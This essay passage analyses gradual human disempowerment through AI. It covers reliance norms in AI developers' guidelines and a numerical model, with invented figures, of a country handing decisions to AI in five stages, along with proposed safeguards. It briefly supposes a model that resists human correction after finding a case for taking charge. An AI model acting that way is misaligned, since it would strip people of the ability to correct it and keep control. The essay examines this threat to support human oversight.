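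These figures neither confirm nor refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, although the two papers share two authors. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, so they could not see whether a user's values shifted over a year of use. If her deeper values had changed, later decisions that matched her new values could count as her own. Their definition also excludes the loss of a skill unless people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. For example, losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not count for someone who has GPS. A society might likewise see no need for the ability to run things without AI until someone wanted to change course.

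### Reliance that a person would endorse

Developers have to write rules about reliance on AI before anyone knows its long-term effects. In the *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and rules out using the models for "undermining human autonomy". Taken alone, the first aim gives most weight to what a user wants now, even if the system helped to create that want. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what its models can do.

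In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection," which may differ from what the person wants in the moment. For example, a user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should take that into account. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life.

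This standard adopts the standpoint of a modestly idealised judge, the user herself after she has thought about it. She doesn't need to know everything or live several lives. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, had earlier recommended treating idealised selves as advisers whom people may decline to follow. Claude usually can't wait for the user to reflect, so it has to guess what she would conclude.

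Other parts of the constitution limit how far such a guess can go. People's trust in AI should depend on whether the AI is reliable, as their trust in an encyclopedia should. If Claude expects that someone would be upset to learn how it was influencing her, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. During the current period of AI development, Claude must also rank its duty not to undermine human oversight above its broader ethical principles, even if it is confident in its reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog praises the constitution's openness to moral truth, but under this rule a model that had found a case for taking charge could not act on it by resisting human correction.

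The rule about reliance works well for code that a user will never want to write herself, but it is less clear when reliance changes what she would endorse. A woman who has let Claude write her personal letters for ten years might be glad on reflection, even though the idea would have dismayed her at the start. She could protect her earlier judgment by telling Claude at the outset that she wants to keep writing to her friends herself. If she later asks it to forget that, as Alice did with her diet, Claude has to guess which request she would endorse on reflection, and the answer may depend on whether she reflects with the values she held when she made the first request or the second.

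## A stepwise handover of control, worked through with numbers

The woman who lets Claude write her letters hands them over one at a time and may never decide how much of her correspondence to give up. A country can hand over public decisions in the same way. This section uses invented figures for a fictional country that does so in five stages, fifteen years apart.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles that a user can have as an AI agent becomes more autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The country's officials could move through these roles. At stage one they operate AI systems that help with building permits. By stage five they observe while the systems set budgets and run the police.

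Each stage brings 5 units of benefit, such as quicker decisions and lower taxes. Stage n also takes away n units of control; later stages take more because they cover more important decisions. If people would give up w units of benefit to keep one unit of control, stage n is worth 5 − w × n units of benefit.

At the start, w is 4. It falls as people get used to the new arrangements, and just before stage n it is 4/n. The loss of control at each stage therefore feels like a loss of 4, and each stage looks like a net gain of 1.

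| Stage | w just before it | Gain from this stage, at that w | All stages so far, at w = 4 | All five stages, at the w just before this one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +1 | −35 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | −2 | −5 |
| 3 | 4/3 | +1 | −9 | +5 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | −20 | +10 |
| 5 | 4/5 | +1 | −35 | +13 |

The founders are the people who vote on stage one, and the heirs are the people who live after stage five. The five stages bring 25 units of benefit and take away 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of control. By the founders' values, with w at 4, the whole handover is worth 25 − 60 = −35. By the heirs' values, with w at 2/3, it is worth 25 − 10 = +15. The five gains of 1 add up to +5, but that total combines gains measured by five different sets of values.

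No stage looks like a mistake to the people who vote on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control in much this way, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that save time or money. Ullmann-Margalit's drifters make similar series of small decisions in their own lives. The founders would have refused stage two, which is worth 5 − 8 = −3 to them, but by the time the country votes on it, w has fallen to 2.

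The handover as a whole is worth 25 − 15w, which becomes positive after stage two, when w is 4/3 and so below the threshold of 5/3. A government that wanted a mandate for the full plan would therefore lose a referendum held before stage one or stage two, but if it waited until just before stage three, it would win the same referendum without having to mislead anyone.

### Von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences

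Economists usually measure a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares using this measure on a policy that changes those preferences to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod is still useful if we know how its length changes.

His main assumption is that preferences are adaptive, meaning that people come to favor whatever situation they are in. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more once she has moved there. The country's preferences are adaptive in this sense, since stage one is worth 1 to people beforehand and 3 afterwards, when w has fallen to 2.

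Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if people prefer each new situation to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier situation gave them. The five stages are such a sequence. He proves that when preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions, no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point. The further conditions are needed, because he also describes someone with adaptive preferences who moves from A to B to C and back to A, and welcomes every move. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) later argues that adaptive preferences also make institutions stable and legitimate.

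Von Weizsäcker (2005) cares about circles because, as he points out in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, people who felt better off after every change but ended up where they began would not have made any progress. If circles are impossible, we can rank one situation above another when an improvement sequence leads to it from the other. By this ranking, the completed handover is better than no handover. Nobody would ever approve reversing it, either. After stage five, undoing that stage would take 5 units of benefit from the heirs and give them back control that they value at only 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3.

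This is a clever solution, but it seems to rule out the wrong danger. The founders are afraid of sliding in one direction, and the solution only prevents going round in circles.

Von Weizsäcker relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom to get from approved steps to a better destination. It says that people would rather embark on an improvement sequence than stay where they are, even though they know their preferences will change. He considers this a weak assumption that everyday life supports. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, accepts it for someone learning to enjoy the piano but finds it much less plausible for alcohol and tobacco, where people also come to want more of what they have had. The founders' position is closer to the smoker's, since they can see the end of the path and value it at −35.

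Vanberg also asks who judges the destination to be better. The person at the start does not, so it must be the economist. An official who trusted the economist's ranking could then argue that the founders were wrong about their own interests and that all five stages should be imposed at once. Von Weizsäcker would presumably object, since he wants to protect people's freedom to choose. But as Vanberg says, if that freedom is what matters, we don't need a single correct ranking.

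The founders could refuse stage one because of where it leads. Von Weizsäcker discusses a majority that likes a proposed law but votes it down because it dislikes what society would later become under it. He calls this "implicit paternalism" and thinks it is against the spirit of a free society, though he expects it to be common. In the founders' case it looks like ordinary prudence. Suppose they think the country will either stop after stage one, which is worth 1 to them, or go all the way, which is worth −35. If p is the chance of going all the way, stage one is worth 1 − 36p, so they should refuse it if p is more than 1/36, or about 3%. They would be overruling people who would have been content, but they would also be leaving those people with more power to decide for themselves.

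A bold government might introduce stages one and two together without waiting for approval. The founders would value the package at 10 − 12 = −2 beforehand and at 10 − 4 = +6 afterwards, with w at 4/3. Von Weizsäcker admires entrepreneurs who do this with new products, such as Steve Jobs. Most people would have voted against the product, but once it exists they are glad to buy it. He thinks a society that put every change to a majority vote would stagnate. That may be right about phones, which each person can choose to stop buying, but individuals can't opt out of an automated police force.

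He justifies judging each change only against the recent past because the past is settled when people decide, while the future is uncertain. This is reasonable for shoppers, who don't know what they will be offered in ten years. It is much less convincing for a government that has published a five-stage plan, since it already knows which changes it intends to make next.

### The same handover under different rules

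The rules for combining earlier and later values give different answers, even though they all start from the same figures.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, with weight a on the founders and 1 − a on the heirs | −35a + 15(1 − a) = 15 − 50a | Rejects the handover if a is above 0.3 |
| The same, with the heirs' scale doubled | −35a + 30(1 − a) = 30 − 65a | Rejects it if a is above about 0.46 |
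| Unanimity, compared with no handover | At w = 4, stage one is worth +1 and the first two together −2 | Allows stage one only |
| Idealised judge who keeps w at 4 and finds a true benefit of b per stage | 5b − 60 | Accepts it if b is above 12 |
| Founders and two later generations, counted equally | −35 + 15 + 15 = −5 | Rejects it |
| Founders and three later generations, counted equally | −35 + 15 + 15 + 15 = +10 | Accepts it |

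If the founders and the heirs get equal weight, the handover averages −10. Including the people who lived between the stages gives six sets of values, from w = 4 to w = 2/3. The handover scores −35, −5, +5, +10, +13 and +15 under these values. The average is +0.5, so a planner who gives all six equal weight approves. Pettigrew's method requires somebody to decide which selves belong to the group, and here that decision determines whether the planner approves the handover.

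The choice of scale can also determine whether the handover scores above or below zero. If the founders get a weight of 0.4, the handover scores −5 on the original scale, but +4 if the heirs feel everything twice as strongly as assumed. Hardly anyone will be able to check which scale is right by having held both sets of values, because the first and last stages are sixty years apart.

Under the unanimity rule the country stops after stage one. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable it is, so the country could stop there even if its AI systems were capable of much more. But the rule prevents further stages only as long as the founders keep their veto. Suppose that before each stage the government asks only for the agreement of people now alive and those who will come later, and counts keeping the current arrangement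 as doing nothing. Stage two is worth 1 to people with w at 2, and more to everyone after them, so it passes. Every other stage passes too, so even unanimity, the strictest of the rules, permits the entire handover.

An idealised judge can correct the founders' estimate of the benefit if, for example, they overlooked the lives that better flood warnings would save. But a judge who shared the founders' concern for control would accept the plan only if the true benefit were more than 12 per stage, well over twice their estimate. A judge who started from the heirs' values would accept it for any benefit above 2. If the benefit were between 2 and 12, the two judges would disagree even though they knew all the same facts.

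Counting generations equally also means, more strangely, that the handover is bound to win if it lasts long enough and every later generation keeps the heirs' values. The founders prevail against two later generations but lose to three. On the doubled scale they lose to two, because −35 + 30 + 30 = +25. A planner who expected the handover to last could therefore count those generations in advance and approve it on the first day.

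### When people learn something instead

So far w has fallen because people got used to having less control. They stopped going to public hearings, forgot how to argue about a budget, and came to see taking part as a chore.

Now suppose that w falls for another reason. The founders set it at 4 because they expected an AI system's mistakes to be very hard to correct. They thought that someone whose pension was wrongly stopped might wait years to get it back. After stage one, people discover that such mistakes take a few days to correct, and with each further stage they find the same in other services. They still want a quick remedy, but they now know that they need less direct control to get it.

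If w falls from 4 to 2/3 along the same path, every figure in both tables stays the same, but the founders' −35 is now based on a factual error that the heirs correct in their +15. The rules cannot distinguish this case from the original, just as identical scores could not distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

In practice people would probably both learn something and lose the habit of deciding. The whole handover becomes acceptable when w drops below 5/3, which is 70% of the way from 4 to 2/3. So if learning accounts for less than 70% of the fall, the founders would still have rejected the plan after learning everything the heirs know. The country could try to estimate learning's share by giving its records to people elsewhere who still value control at 4. If their w falls to 1.5, the handover is worth 25 − 22.5 = +2.5 to them, and the facts alone are enough to justify it. If their w falls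 only to 2, the handover is worth −5 to them, and the rest of its appeal to the heirs comes from having lived with it.

### A procedure for assessing a handover

The country should set up its safeguards before stage one, since most people will like the full plan once stage two is complete.

It could begin by recording what the founders think. A survey should ask how many extra weeks they would wait for a permit if a person decided it, or how much more tax they would pay to keep elected control of the police. Asking whether they value "human control" would be nearly useless, because their grandchildren could interpret the phrase however they liked. The founders should also write down their factual assumptions, such as how long they expect it to take to restore a wrongly stopped pension, so that later readers can tell which fears came true.

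The record should include the spread of opinion as well as the average. Suppose that a fifth of the founders have a w of 16 and the rest have a w of 1. The average is still 4, but four fifths of the country would approve of all five stages from the outset, since the plan is worth +10 to them. The remaining fifth would value it at −215. A referendum would therefore approve the plan even though averaging everyone's valuations would reject it, and the country would have to decide what it owes to the minority. Even a good record can fail, because people can misjudge how much something is worth to them if they have never had to do without it.

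The founders should also limit the total control that the country gives up. The country has found that requiring each stage to gain more than it loses doesn't block any stage. A cap of 5 units of control per stage doesn't either. A total cap of 2 units would allow stage one but block stage two, which would bring the total to 3.

Such a limit works only if somebody keeps an honest count of the control handed over. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and suggests long-term studies and forecasting methods that might warn them earlier. Each ministry could also stay within its own limit while the country as a whole lost far more control. This risk is greater because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the pressures on one part of society spill over into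 others.

Rival countries may make the limit harder to keep. If refusing a stage meant falling behind by 4 units, even the founders would accept stage two, since 5 + 4 − 8 = +1. They would still reject all five stages together, since 25 + 20 − 60 = −15. Competition can therefore lead people to accept changes one stage at a time that they would reject as a whole.

Later voters can raise the limit. The founders could make it unchangeable, but that would be lock-in. As a compromise, voters could be allowed to raise it only after officials have run the affected services themselves for a year. That year would be the closest a country could come to switching off the brain stimulator before asking the patient. It might not be close enough, because people who have forgotten how to run a service will run it badly and conclude they were right to give it up.

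Someone outside the change should judge it too. A few districts could keep human officials throughout, and their residents could examine the records before each stage. The government should choose the districts by lottery, as Colne could have chosen pupils for its human teachers. But if von Weizsäcker is right, people everywhere come to favor what they have. He observes that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care, and doubts that any could be persuaded to switch. Residents of an exempt district might reject the handover out of the same loyalty. They might also miss something that only experience could teach them. Their verdict is most useful when they start out skeptical and the records change their minds, because loyalty can't explain that change.

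Finally, the country must be able to reverse the handover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. They may still have effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But these may survive only on paper. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions that treat human judgment as a delay keep bypassing it, until people can still vote but lack the expertise to challenge a decision. Regular practice would help. Officials could take over one service for a month every year, without warning, and publish how it went.

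People may keep the ability to reverse the handover and never use it. The founders would have wanted to reverse it if its benefit fell below 12 units per stage, but the heirs would do so only below 2. If the systems began to fail slowly, the heirs would therefore put up with a long decline before they acted. Meanwhile, they would be paying officials to practise work that hardly anyone wanted them to do, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut that practice first.
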